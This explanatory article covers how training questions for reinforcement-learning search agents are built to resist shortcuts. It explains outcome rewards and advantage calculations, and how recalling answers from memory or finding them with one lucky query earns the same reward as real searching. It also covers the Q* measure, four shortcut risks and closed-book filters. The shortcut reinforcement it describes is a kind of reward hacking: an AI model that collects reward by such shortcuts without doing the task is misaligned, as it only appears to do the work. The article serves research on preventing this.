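# Building shortcut-resistant training questions for search agents

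## What are search agents trained on, and why do the questions matter?

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by looking things up. It writes queries, reads what a search engine or a document collection returns, and decides when it has enough information to answer. Commercial "deep research" products work this way, and so do many smaller agents that universities and companies publish openly.

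Developers make a search agent by training an existing language model further, often with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program compares each final answer with a recorded correct one, and the training procedure makes whatever the model did in its successful attempts more likely. A model may reach the correct answer by patient searching, but it may also remember it, find it with one lucky query, or work it out from a single clue without needing the others. These alternatives to searching are called shortcuts, and when only the final answer counts, they receive the same reward as a full search. Since 2025, researchers have published many papers on one response, which is to write training questions on which shortcuts fail.

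### One attempt, from question to reward

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an early recipe that later projects built on. The model receives a question and writes out its reasoning. When it lacks a fact, it writes a query between two special markers. The program running the model stops it there, sends the query to the search engine and pastes the top three passages into the text. The model reasons about the passages, then either searches again or writes a final answer between another pair of markers. If it produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line telling it to rethink. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches its limit on actions. One complete attempt at a question is called a rollout.

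Then comes the reward. In Search-R1 it is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key word for word (after extraction from the markers) and 0 if it does not. This is an outcome reward, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, write the general form as

R(q, τ) = g(ŷ(τ), y)

where q is the question, τ the rollout, ŷ(τ) the final answer that the rollout ends in, y the answer key and g the comparison between the two. The rollout may contain thirty searches or none. It enters the formula only through its last line.

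A reward this crude takes almost no compute, does not depend on a second model's opinion of the work, and saves the builder a great deal of labour. Supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative, trains the model to imitate recordings of successful attempts, so somebody must first produce those recordings, including every query, passage and step of reasoning. *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites their expense as the reason for the move to reinforcement learning, which needs only questions and their answers.

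Once a builder has settled on a model, a search engine and an outcome reward, the question set is the main thing left to choose. Li and colleagues require tasks that are hard to answer from memory and whose answers can be checked in an easy, stable and objective way. The questions also matter in supervised fine-tuning, because the recordings usually come from a stronger model working through the same kind of question. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for instance, trained its agents purely by imitation, on attempts made by the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An agent trained this way also learns to imitate any shortcuts in the recordings.

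### Eight attempts at one question

To see how an outcome reward ends up reinforcing shortcuts, one needs a little of the training method. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which an early agent called *ReSearch* (2025) used without any recorded reasoning steps to imitate. For each question the model produces a group of rollouts, and the method scores each rollout against the others in its group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) gives the standard formula for the score, known as the advantage:

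advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the text of that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The push applies to everything the model wrote along the way, reasoning and queries included. (Jin and colleagues left the retrieved passages out of the update, since the model did not write them.)

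Suppose a model attempts one question eight times. It answers correctly from memory twice, answers correctly after real searching once, and fails five times. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484, so each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29 and each failure gets about −0.77. Training therefore reinforces each remembered answer as strongly as the searched one.

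A builder can repair this in two ways. The first is to change the question so that the model can't answer it from memory. If the two memory attempts then fail and the searching attempt still succeeds, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.331. The second is to keep the question and change the reward so that it also depends on how the model reached the answer. If a correct answer that rests on search earns a bonus of, say, half a point, the advantages are as follows:

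| Rollouts | Original question, outcome reward | New question, outcome reward | Original question, search bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that rely on memory | +1.29 | −0.38 | +0.96 |
| One that searches and succeeds | +1.29 | +2.65 | +1.82 |
| Five that fail either way | −0.77 | −0.38 | −0.75 |

With the bonus, training reinforces searching more than remembering, but it still reinforces remembering, whereas with the new question it discourages remembering. A harsher reward could also do this by giving no credit for remembered answers, but the training program would then need a reliable way to detect which answers the model remembered. With the new question, only the builder needs to know what the model remembers, and only before training.

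The middle column assumes that the searching attempt still succeeds when the question changes. If it fails too, all eight rewards are 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such questions zero-variance prompts. A question that all eight attempts answer from memory is also zero-variance and produces no update, so it mostly wastes computing time. A question that the model answers from memory only now and then is more harmful, because the remembered answers score higher than the failed attempts and training reinforces them.

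*Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation and addresses the problem through the reward. It points out that rewarding correctness alone gives equal credit to an answer from memory, an answer based on retrieved evidence, and an answer the model remembered after some redundant searching. Its reward also gives extra credit for answering directly when the model already knows the answer, on the view that a capable agent should search only when it needs to. A correct answer from memory is a fast answer for someone using an agent, but a question that allows one is a bad exercise for teaching an agent to search. How much effort the questions deserve therefore depends partly on whether a builder is thinking about using the agent or teaching it to search.

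### The first training sets

The first wave of agents was trained on existing questions rather than purpose-built ones. Jin and colleagues merged the training portions of two collections, for a total of about 150,000 questions. Natural Questions contains ordinary queries that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia. HotpotQA contains multi-hop questions, which need several facts and often require using the result of one lookup to do the next.

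Neither collection requires much searching. Xu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model with a search tool, eight times on questions from each and counted its searches.

| Collection | Average searches per question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.3 | 83.1% |
| HotpotQA | 2.1 | 82.9% |
| MuSiQue | 2.7 | 64.4% |

Even MuSiQue, a later multi-hop collection designed to resist single lookups, has chains of two to four steps and averages fewer than three searches per question.

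Models can answer many of these questions from memory too. Jin and colleagues trained the same models on the same questions by reinforcement learning, but without a search engine. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 29.7% on Natural Questions this way, against 48.0% for its counterpart with search. On HotpotQA the scores were 24.2% and 43.3%. The model without search therefore reached more than half of the searching model's score on both, which shows how much reward was available without searching. The searching model did not necessarily draw half its answers from memory, since the two may have got different questions right.

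Training with an outcome reward but no search roughly doubled the score of the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, from 13.4% when asked for a direct answer before training to 27.0% afterward. Some of that gain probably came from learning the expected phrasing, because exact matching marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently from the answer key. Some of it may have come from better recall.

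Search-R1 still learned to search when searching helped. It beat the baselines without trained search, and its number of searches per question rose during training. But its training questions limited what it could learn. An agent that practises on questions needing only one or two lookups has no chance to learn what to do when the tenth query turns up nothing.

The clearest evidence that the questions matter comes from changing them while keeping the rest of the training setup the same. Xu and colleagues used the Search-R1 framework to train one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on the old mixture and another on synthetic questions that took 4.9 searches on average. On FRAMES, a human-written set that neither had trained on, the model trained on the old mixture scored 26.2% and the one trained on synthetic questions scored 32.3%. The gap was smaller on MuSiQue's test questions, at 18.9%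 against 22.3%. The gains are moderate, and the synthetic questions differed from the old ones in more than the number of searches, but both models were trained with an outcome reward.

### BrowseComp

Most builders now imitate the questions in BrowseComp, a test that OpenAI researchers released in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions are hard to answer by browsing, but their answers are short and easy to check. The question writers worked backwards, starting with an answer, finding facts about it, and then composing a question from those facts.

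In a made-up example, a question writer picks an obscure botanist and collects four facts about her: she was born in a port town, taught at a school that later burned down, named a moss after her brother, and published all her papers within six years. The question lists these facts without any names and asks who she was. Someone starting from the question has thousands of botanists to consider and no distinctive phrase to search for, though someone who already has the name can confirm the facts fairly quickly. This is a multi-constraint question because each clue is weak alone, but the four together are meant to fit one person.

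In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 830 such questions on a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so that different agents could search the same material. Each question rested on 6.1 evidence documents on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the counts of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.7 above, made 10.6 searches per question with a classic keyword search engine and answered only 15.5% correctly. The two studies used different document collections and search tools, so the ratio between their search counts is rough, but there is little doubt that these questions took more searches. GPT-5 made 23.2 searches per question with the same keyword engine and scored 55.9%. A Search-R1 model scored 3.86%. GPT-5 is a far stronger model to begin with, so training questions alone don't explain the difference between their scores, but it suggests how little the older recipe prepared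 an agent for this kind of search.

The answers are "easy to check" only in the sense that a program can compare a short answer with the key. Establishing that the web supports the key takes more work. Chen and colleagues needed 14 student annotators and more than 400 hours to document the evidence behind the questions. An outcome reward depends only on the program's comparison, with the key assumed to be correct.

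Scores on BrowseComp have risen fast. In late 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced a score of 60.2% for its Kimi K2 Thinking model as a record. By mid-2026, its successor, Kimi K3, scored 91.2%, a figure Deng and colleagues also list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 gives 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Teams of agents score slightly higher, with Steel's leaderboard listing 92.2% for four GPT-5.6 Sol agents in parallel and 93.3% for a multi-agent version of Claude Mythos 5. Scores for small models have also risen, and AREX-2, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scores 84.0%.

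These scores come from different set-ups, so differences of a point or so mean little. Claude Opus 5, for example, had a budget of 10 million tokens per question (a token is a word or part of one). Kimi K3 scored 90.4% instead of 91.2% when it could not compress its earlier notes. Traces of a famous test's answers also leak onto the web. Anthropic rechecked its results for Claude Opus 4.6 and found more cases in which the model had reached the answer by an unintended route. Correcting for them lowered the best single agent's score slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%.

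Single agents score above 90% on BrowseComp, which leaves little room to rank the best systems, and developers may be moving to other tests. Anthropic's November 2026 launch table for Claude Fable 5.2, as reproduced in Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*, lists web research results on a different test, WANDR, and does not include BrowseComp.

BrowseComp is still an appealing pattern for training questions. It suits the outcome reward unusually well because its short answers are easy to check but hard to find from the clues. Writing questions backwards from the answer also suits automation, since a program can start with a document or an entity, fix the answer and gather clues around it. Xu and colleagues adopted this reverse order to keep their generated questions faithful to the evidence. Open agents also trailed proprietary ones on this kind of question. When Li, Zhang and colleagues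 (2025) trained an open agent in *WebSailor*, published in July 2025, they cited BrowseComp as the benchmark on which proprietary systems had shown abilities previously out of reach.

Training on BrowseComp itself would spoil it as a test, and its 1,266 questions are very few beside the 150,000 used to train Search-R1. Human writers are too slow and too expensive to make up the difference. Builders therefore turned to language models to write questions of the same form in bulk, and the survey of reinforcement learning for deep research counts six projects that had released new datasets of constructed questions by September 2025. Several of them mask names or blur dates so that a direct lookup fails. It is easy enough to produce questions with many clues, no names and one short answer. But as Deng and colleagues argue, a question can have an elaborate structure and still leave an agent a much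 easier way to the answer.

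## Why can a question that looks hard be easy to solve?

The problem is older than today's search agents. HotpotQA, which supplied some of Search-R1's training questions, appeared in 2018 as a reading test. In its standard form, a model received a question and ten Wikipedia paragraphs. Two contained the facts that the question writer wanted it to combine. A program chose the other eight as distractors because their wording resembled the question. A correct answer was supposed to show that the model had combined the two paragraphs, but in 2019 two research groups found that a model could often answer correctly without doing so.

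### Two-step questions answered in one step

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that could not combine paragraphs. It used BERT, a language model of the time, to read each of the ten paragraphs separately, and returned the answer from the paragraph that looked most likely to contain one. This model scored 67.08 on F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the answer key on a scale of 0 to 100. The best multi-hop system in their comparison scored 69.76.

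One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects. The writer meant the model to find that the reserve protects bonobos, and then that the bonobo's former name is pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs provided with the question describes an animal, so a model can take the former name from there and ignore the reserve.

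People can also often answer this kind of question with part of the evidence missing. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 questions that each had two necessary paragraphs, one leading to the other, but withheld one of the two. The students scored 82.06, compared with 87.37 for a group that saw all ten paragraphs.

The researchers then sorted 100 such questions by hand. Only 27 needed both steps. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo case, and 26 were easy because the question gave more information than needed. One of these asked about the founder of Kaiser Ventures and added that he was an American industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so the description was unnecessary. Eight were not two-step questions to begin with, and four had faulty answer keys.

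Weak distractors stop being a problem when a search agent has to search all of Wikipedia instead of the ten paragraphs, because Wikipedia describes plenty of animals. Superfluous information is part of the question, so it remains a problem whatever the agent searches.

When Min and colleagues made their one-paragraph model work from all of Wikipedia, its score fell to 38.40. Much of that fall came from a crude search method. The model scored 39.12 with 500 retrieved paragraphs per question, and 53.12 when the researchers added the two necessary paragraphs to the 500. With better search, the model could therefore have regained a good part of the lost score while still using the shortcut.

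Replacing the distractors helped only partly. When the researchers chose new ones that fooled their model, its score dropped from 67.08 to 46.84, but the score recovered to 60.10 after they retrained the model on questions with the same kind of distractor.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence without seeing the others and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked correctly for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. Finding the right sentence is easier than answering, so the figure somewhat overstates how many questions such a model could answer. One question asks in which city the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. The question's writer expected the model to go from the family to the Oberoi Group and from there to Delhi. But the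 sentence that mentions Delhi also contains the words "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so it can be found by matching words, as a keyword search engine does.

These experiments proved that a model could skip a step, but not how often ordinary models, which were free to combine paragraphs, did so. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking a model the same question twice, each time with a different one of the two necessary facts removed, and keeping the answer the model was more confident in. If that answer was correct, the model had reached it without seeing both facts together, which they called disconnected reasoning. XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points came from combining facts. A much simpler and older type of network earned about as many points from combining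 facts, so most of the apparent progress on HotpotQA came from models getting better at skipping steps.

### How MuSiQue tested every link

In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) set out to build a collection of questions that would resist shortcuts from the start. Adding steps to a question does not prevent shortcuts. Suppose a model gets each step of a chain right with probability p, and gets the last step right without the earlier ones with probability r. Working through all k steps succeeds with probability pᵏ at most, while skipping to the end succeeds with probability r however long the chain is. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, working through the steps is more successful on a two-step question (0.64 against 0.5), but skipping is more successful on a four-step question (0.5 against 0.41). The longer chain looks harder but makes the shortcut relatively more attractive,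 so a builder who wants long chains has to reduce r.

MuSiQue's builders did so by joining simple questions into chains and testing each link. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" mentions that answer, so the two combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Before accepting a pair, they blanked out the name and gave a trained model "Who succeeded ___?" together with the right paragraph and nine distractors. If the model still found the answer, the second question didn't depend on the first, and they discarded the pair. The full requirement is

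M(qᵢ with aⱼ blanked out; C) ≠ aᵢ for every link from step j to step i, and

M(qᵢ; no text) ≠ aᵢ for every step i

where M is the model, qᵢ and aᵢ are the question and answer of step i, and C is the set of paragraphs. The second line is an early closed-book filter, since it rejects anything the model can answer with nothing to read.

Only 26.5% of the candidate second questions passed the filtering. People then wrote the remaining chains as natural questions, about 25,000 in total. A model restricted to one paragraph scored 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. The best score that Trivedi and colleagues could get by disconnected reasoning was 68.8 on HotpotQA and 37.8 on MuSiQue. When they left the link test out of the construction, the one-paragraph model's score rose to 59.2, so the test accounts for most of the reduction.

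People scored only 6.5 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA (78.0 against 84.5), while the one-paragraph model scored 32.8 points lower. Confusing or wrong questions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the model's drop, which came mainly because MuSiQue is much harder to answer by a shortcut.

A question passed the link test if the models that Trivedi and colleagues trained in 2021, which read ten paragraphs at a time, failed to find a shortcut. A stronger model, or one given different documents, could still find one. The test also requires a builder to know the order of the steps in advance, but an agent can start a BrowseComp-style question with any clue and ignore the rest.

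### The cheapest route to an answer

Deng and colleagues deal with this by measuring a question's difficulty by the cheapest way of solving it, whichever clues that uses. Let C be the set of all clues in the question and y* the correct answer. For any subset P of the clues, the answer set is

Ans(P) = {x : x satisfies every clue in P}

One clue in the made-up botanist question was that she came from a port town. The answer set of that clue alone contains every botanist born in one. All four clues together are meant to leave only her, so that Ans(C) = {y*}. A subset of the clues is *identifying* if it also leaves only the correct answer. If no other botanist named a moss after a brother, the moss clue is identifying by itself, and an agent can ignore the port town, the burned school and the six years of papers.

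The next ingredient is the cost of searching. Deng and colleagues imagine a solver with no prior knowledge of the subject. It may use a name or other detail in a query only if the question or an earlier result has supplied it. It may answer only after it has retrieved evidence that its answer satisfies an identifying subset of the clues. A *valid route* for a subset P is a sequence of queries that obeys these rules and gathers the evidence for P. Writing Q(P) for the number of queries in the shortest such route, they define

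Q* = the minimum of Q(P) over all identifying subsets P

The minimum covers other routes besides the one the builder intended. This imaginary solver makes, on average, at least Q* retrievals in its successful attempts.

Hard-looking questions can be easy partly because, under this definition, adding a clue to a question that already identifies its answer never makes it harder. Every subset of clues that identified the answer before still does, so every old route still works, and the new clue may open a shorter one. A builder who wants a harder question has to replace or weaken clues.

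Two other quantities limit how low Q* can go. The first, M(P), is the number of retrievals needed to gather the evidence for P if the solver could type any query at all, including queries with names it hasn't learned yet. It is large when the evidence is spread over many pages. The second, dep(P), is the length of the dependency chain. In any route, some queries need a name or fact that an earlier query found, and these form chains. The quantity dep(P) is the length of the longest chain in the route where that longest chain is as short as possible. The bound is

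Q* ≥ the minimum, over identifying subsets P, of max{M(P), dep(P)}

The proof starts with the shortest valid route for any identifying subset P. This route gathers all the evidence for P, so it contains at least M(P) queries. Its longest chain has at least dep(P) queries, so the whole route is at least as long as the larger of M(P) and dep(P). This holds for every identifying subset, including the one with the shortest route overall.

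Both quantities are necessary because either can be small while the other is large. If the four facts about the botanist are on four separate pages, checking them all takes four retrievals, but the chain may be only two queries long, because one query finds her name and the others depend only on that name. If a single obituary contains all four facts but appears only in searches for her name, someone who already knows the name needs one retrieval, while a solver who needs three dependent lookups to find it has a chain of four.

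In the extreme case, a question can be solved with a single query. Suppose the solver can write a query using only what is in the question, and the result contains the evidence for an identifying subset P. That query is a valid route of length one, so Q* ≤ Q(P) ≤ 1. The solver needs evidence to answer, which takes at least one retrieval, so Q* ≥ 1. Therefore Q* = 1, however many facts the question was built from.

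Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* that ordinary descriptive clues can make a question easier than it looks. Their example asks for a song by the singer Jay Chou that came out in 2003, is a ballad, lasts more than four minutes and features piano. An agent can type the whole description into a search engine, which already indexes dates and genres, and get back a handful of candidates. It doesn't have to list the singer's songs and check each one, as the question seems to require. Each extra clue of this kind gives the search engine more to match.

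### From four lookups to one

Another made-up question is "Which town is the birthplace of the person who founded the press that published the first book by the winner of the 1931 Harrow Bay poetry prize?"

A solver has to look up the winner, then the winner's first publisher, then that publisher's founder, and then the founder's birthplace. If each fact is on its own page and each query after the first needs the name found by the previous one, then M and dep are both 4, and the shortest route takes four queries.

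Now suppose that the builder names the press in the question, perhaps to make the sentence easier to read, and calls it Tern House. The solver can then find the town in two queries, one for the founder of Tern House and one for the founder's birthplace. The prize and its winner are still in the question, but the solver no longer needs them. This shortcut works only if the remaining clues still identify the town. If two presses were called Tern House, the solver would need the prize winner to tell them apart, which would take more queries.

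Finally, the version that leaves the press unnamed is easy if a local newspaper once profiled the press's founder, giving her birthplace and mentioning that her press published the first book by the winner of the 1931 Harrow Bay prize. A query about the prize finds the article, which confirms everything the solver needs.

| Version of the question | Retrievals to gather evidence, M | Dependency chain, dep | Cheapest route, Q* |
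|---|---|---|---|
| Press unnamed, four facts on four pages | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Press named in the question | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Press unnamed, one article has every fact and the first query finds it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The builder's plan has four steps in every row. The first and last rows even have the same wording, and differ only by a newspaper article that the builder may never have seen. The difficulty depends on both the question and the searchable documents, so reading the question more carefully would not reveal the problem. Min and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about HotpotQA, where the bonobo question was easy only because it appeared with nine paragraphs that described no animals.

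### Four shortcut risks

Deng and colleagues group the reasons a hard-looking question can be easy to solve into four risks. For each risk, they give an example of a question that an agent answered sooner than the builder intended.

**Evidence co-coverage** means that one retrieved page or snippet supports several clues at once, which lowers M. Deng and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the name of a Pacific holding company whose history goes back to businesses that a prominent hotelier started in Apia in the early 1900s. The agent's first query combined the place, the period, the hospitality trade and the words "holding company". One snippet in the results named Grey Investment Group, a Samoan investor, and mentioned its work in tourism and hospitality and its assets around the Pacific. As they summarise it, the snippet doesn't mention the hotelier or the early 1900s,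 so their imaginary solver might have had to search again before answering. An agent training on an outcome reward earns full credit for naming the company straight away.

**Single-clue selectivity** means that one clue, or a small group of clues, leaves only the answer or a few candidates. It gives the solver more identifying subsets to choose from, and some of them may be cheap to verify. The example asks for a year in the middle of the twentieth century and describes it through what the question calls four converging threads:

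- In that year, an important convention on the protection of displaced persons opened for signature.
- The UN agency that administers the convention has a mandate overlapping with that of a larger body, which joined the UN system more than fifty years after a human-made object first reached another celestial body.
- In the last week of June, a US television network broadcast its first regular programmes in colour.
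- Two famous martial artists met in a grappling match in a country through which the Paraná River flows.

The agent searched only for the colour broadcast. The results pointed to June 1951, so the agent treated 1951 as the main candidate while it checked the other threads. Searching for the convention would have worked just as well, since people commonly call it the 1951 Refugee Convention. The thread about the larger body gives no information about the year. It makes the question longer and look harder, but an agent can skip it and still find the answer. The form of the answer is also a weakness, because the middle of a century contains a few dozen years at most, and almost any dated event will rule out nearly all of them.

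**Exposed constants** are names, titles, exact values or distinctive phrases in the question that an agent can copy into a query. They shorten the dependency chain because the agent no longer has to discover them. In the published case, the question asks for a regional leader of a North American forestry union in the late 1980s. It disguises the union by saying that its acronym could also stand for a water association or a wrestling organisation, and the leader's city by saying that its name means "grizzly bear" in an Indigenous language. But it also reports his public statement that the people of the province want to work, not protest. The agent searched for that statement almost word for word, along with the union's acronym and the city's name, Kelowna, and found Jack Munro's name in the second round of the search.

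The question's builder hid two names behind riddles but left the most searchable item, a quotation, undisguised. The riddles hardly slowed the agent down, since it had both names by its second round. Deng and colleagues note that a quotation like this one can fit two categories, because it is easy to search for and may also single out one person.

**Prior-knowledge binding** means that the model connects the clues to the answer from memory, before any search has supplied evidence. The example question asks for the name of a legendary queen. Its clues start with a coastal town that still has a mechanical marvel from the age of telegraphy. They then lead to a Roman conqueror associated with the town, who later crossed a boundary river in defiance of the republic, and to a naval battle whose aftermath led to the queen's death. The agent proposed Cleopatra before it made any queries. Most readers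 who recognise Caesar and the Rubicon could also answer without identifying the town.

The agent did search afterwards, but its query already contained Cleopatra's name, and it retrieved a page with the answer. The record therefore contains a search and a supporting page, although neither helped the agent find the answer. Unlike the other three risks, this one leaves Q* unchanged. The route is just as long for a solver with no prior knowledge, but the agent doesn't take it. Weakening the evidence trail would not help, so builders use closed-book filters instead.

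### How common each cause is

Four chosen examples prove that each risk exists, but not how often it occurs. Xu and colleagues provide a rough count from a separate project. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write questions that would take between three and seven searches, then had the same model try to solve them. At least one attempt reached the recorded answer in 71% of cases, but the question also needed as many searches as planned in only 18% of cases. About three quarters of the questions with a confirmed answer were therefore easier than planned, even though the model had searched for the facts itself and had a target number of searches.

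To find out why, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the cause of each failure from two records, one of how the question was created and one of how the agent solved it. The shares below are for questions that proved too easy. The last column gives the nearest equivalent in Deng and colleagues' scheme.

| Cause | Share | Nearest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information co-location: the necessary facts were in one document | 35% | Evidence co-coverage |
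| Overly specific question | 31% | Single-clue selectivity, perhaps with exposed constants |
| Multi-query collapse: one query retrieved facts from several documents | 21% | No separate name, but it lowers M |
| Superficial complexity | 13% | No clear equivalent |

The agreement is closest on co-location, which is another name for evidence co-coverage. Multi-query collapse doesn't quite fit Deng and colleagues' description of that risk, because the facts are on different pages and one search happens to return them all. Their mathematics still covers it, since M counts retrievals rather than pages. Together the two causes account for 56% of the easy questions, and in both, a single search returned what the question writer had expected to take several.

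That share probably depends on the search tool. Xu and colleagues used a fixed copy of Wikipedia and a tool that returned three passages per query. A tool that returned ten passages would give one query more chances to find two facts, and the open web has many more pages that already combine the facts.

"Overly specific question" appears to correspond to single-clue selectivity, but this match is based mostly on the name because Xu and colleagues explain only co-location and multi-query collapse. Judging mostly by its name too, "superficial complexity" seems to fit the thread in the 1951 question that has no bearing on the year.

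The list does not include memory. This is only weak evidence that memory was unimportant, because Xu and colleagues had instructed their search agent to rely on retrieved information and not to use its own knowledge in its queries or its answer. An agent that followed this instruction would rarely have shown the Cleopatra pattern, so there would have been few cases to label as memory.

Some caution about the percentages is also warranted because one model wrote the questions, solved them and diagnosed what had gone wrong. A person sorting the same records might separate "overly specific" from "superficial" differently. The broad result is easier to trust than the exact shares because Deng and colleagues found two of the same main causes, overlapping evidence and overly revealing clues, in a different way.

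### Where the framework stops

The framework assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer. If two people satisfy every clue, no subset of the clues identifies a single person, so the minimum that defines Q* is taken over an empty set. Deng and colleagues set such a minimum to infinity by convention, so the formula, taken literally, would rate a defective question as the hardest of all. A builder has to establish separately that the answer is unique before using the measure.

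A second assumption is that the imaginary solver has no prior knowledge, which isn't true of any real agent. An agent may remember the final answer, as in the Cleopatra case, or a link in the middle of a chain. For example, an agent that remembers that the prize winner's first book came from Tern House can skip the first two lookups of the four-step question. A high Q* therefore guarantees a long search only for a solver that remembers nothing useful.

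A low Q* doesn't guarantee a short search either, because it describes the shortest route, which contains no wrong turns. Suppose a query finds a list of 300 botanists born in port towns, and the right botanist's biography confirms all the remaining clues. The shortest route takes two queries, one for the list and one for the biography, but a solver that can't tell which name to pick may open many other biographies first. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their measure of average search effort counts only successful attempts, so it can be low even for a solver that succeeds rarely and by luck.

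Wu and colleagues measure the part that Q* leaves out. If one of N candidates is correct and nothing indicates which, a solver that checks them one at a time will examine (N + 1)/2 of them on average, or about 150 of the 300 botanists. To rule out such hints, Wu and colleagues use clues based on a hash function, which turns text into a random-looking string of characters. The agent receives the string and has to find, for example, the song whose title produces it. The agent can check a title quickly, but searching the web for the string is useless, so it has to collect titles and test them.

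This almost completely removes the shortcut in the Jay Chou example, but it also removes most of what a search agent normally has to learn, which is how to turn a description into a good query. Hash clues may be good practice in thorough enumeration, but training an agent to handle questions like the botanist one still requires descriptive clues, and one of those might reveal too much.

The last difficulty is that, in practice, nobody can compute Q* for a question on the open web. Finding the answer set of even one clue would require a complete list of everything that satisfies it, and finding the route that takes the least effort would require comparing every sequence of queries that a search engine accepts. Deng and colleagues therefore use recorded attempts instead, looking at how many searches an agent made and how early the answer appeared.

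## How are questions that a model can answer from memory removed?

The measure Q* describes the route that takes the least work for a solver with no prior knowledge, so it can't show whether a particular model already knows the answer. Builders usually check this with a closed-book filter, which removes every question that a model answers correctly without tools.

### Eight attempts without a search engine

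The filter needs a question, its answer key, a model and a number of attempts, k.

1. Switch off the model's tools and give it only the question.
2. Sample k separate answers, with enough randomness that they can differ.
3. Compare each answer with the answer key.
4. Discard the question if any of the k answers is correct. Otherwise keep it.

A question is removed if the model answers it correctly from memory even once. A milder rule that discarded only the questions the model usually gets right would keep those it remembers only occasionally, which do the most harm in training.

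Even this strict rule lets many of them through. If the model recalls the answer with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the question passes the filter with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of recall per attempt | Passes with k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 | below 0.001 |
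| 50% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

With eight attempts, the filter removes nearly every question that the model can answer from memory fairly reliably, but one that the model answers correctly only one time in ten still has a 43% chance of passing. Getting that chance below 5% would take 29 attempts.

Such a question can lead training to reinforce answering from memory. If the model recalls the answer as often with its tools as without them, a training group of eight rollouts has a 57% chance of containing at least one remembered answer.

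The same formula applies to lucky guesses. The question about a year in the middle of the twentieth century has perhaps 30 plausible answers. A model that picks one at random is right with probability 1/30, so the question passes an eight-attempt filter about 76% of the time. Avoiding questions with so few plausible answers is safer than relying on the filter to remove them.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon applied the filter to 36,614 questions from an existing collection. The team ran eight tool-free attempts at each question, using the model that they were about to train, and discarded every question with at least one correct answer. This removed about a quarter of the set. They then ran eight more attempts at each remaining question with tools and kept only those that the model solved one, two or three times, which left about 2,200.

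Running the closed-book filter first saved computation, because a tool-free attempt is a single piece of text, while an attempt with tools in this project could run to 100 tool calls. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order for a collection of more than 100,000 search samples. Its builders removed the questions a model could answer without tools, then made eight attempts at each remaining question.

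The attempts with tools were meant to measure difficulty. The model never solved 15.5% of the questions and always solved 31.4%, and neither group would have taught it anything. But keeping questions that the model rarely solves can also keep questions whose answers it occasionally recalls. Suppose the model cannot find an answer by searching but recalls it 10% of the time. The question passes the closed-book filter with probability 0.43. The model then has a 0.56 chance of answering correctly in one to three of the attempts with tools, so the question ends up in the training set about 24% of the time. If the model had no memory of the answer, it would never solve the question, and the builder would discard it. The published counts don't show how many of the 2,200 questions were solved only from memory.

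### Broken questions pass too

The closed-book filter keeps questions that a model fails without tools. These include questions with wrong answer keys as well as questions that require searching, so the filter raises the proportion of faulty questions. If 100 of 1,000 candidates have a wrong key and the filter removes a quarter of the other 900, the faulty proportion rises from 10% to about 13%.

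Du, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSeeker*, add an open-book test to deal with this. OpenSeeker is a search agent from Shanghai Jiao Tong University whose training data are public. Its builders wrote each question from a group of linked web pages, after extracting the important entities and the connections between them. They kept a question only if a strong model met two conditions:

M(q; no tools) ≠ y

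M(q; source material) = y

Here M is the model, q is the question, y is the answer key, and the source material is everything the builders extracted from the pages. If the model answers correctly without tools, the question doesn't require searching. If it fails even when given the source material, the builders assume that the reasoning behind the question is flawed or that the question writer made something up.

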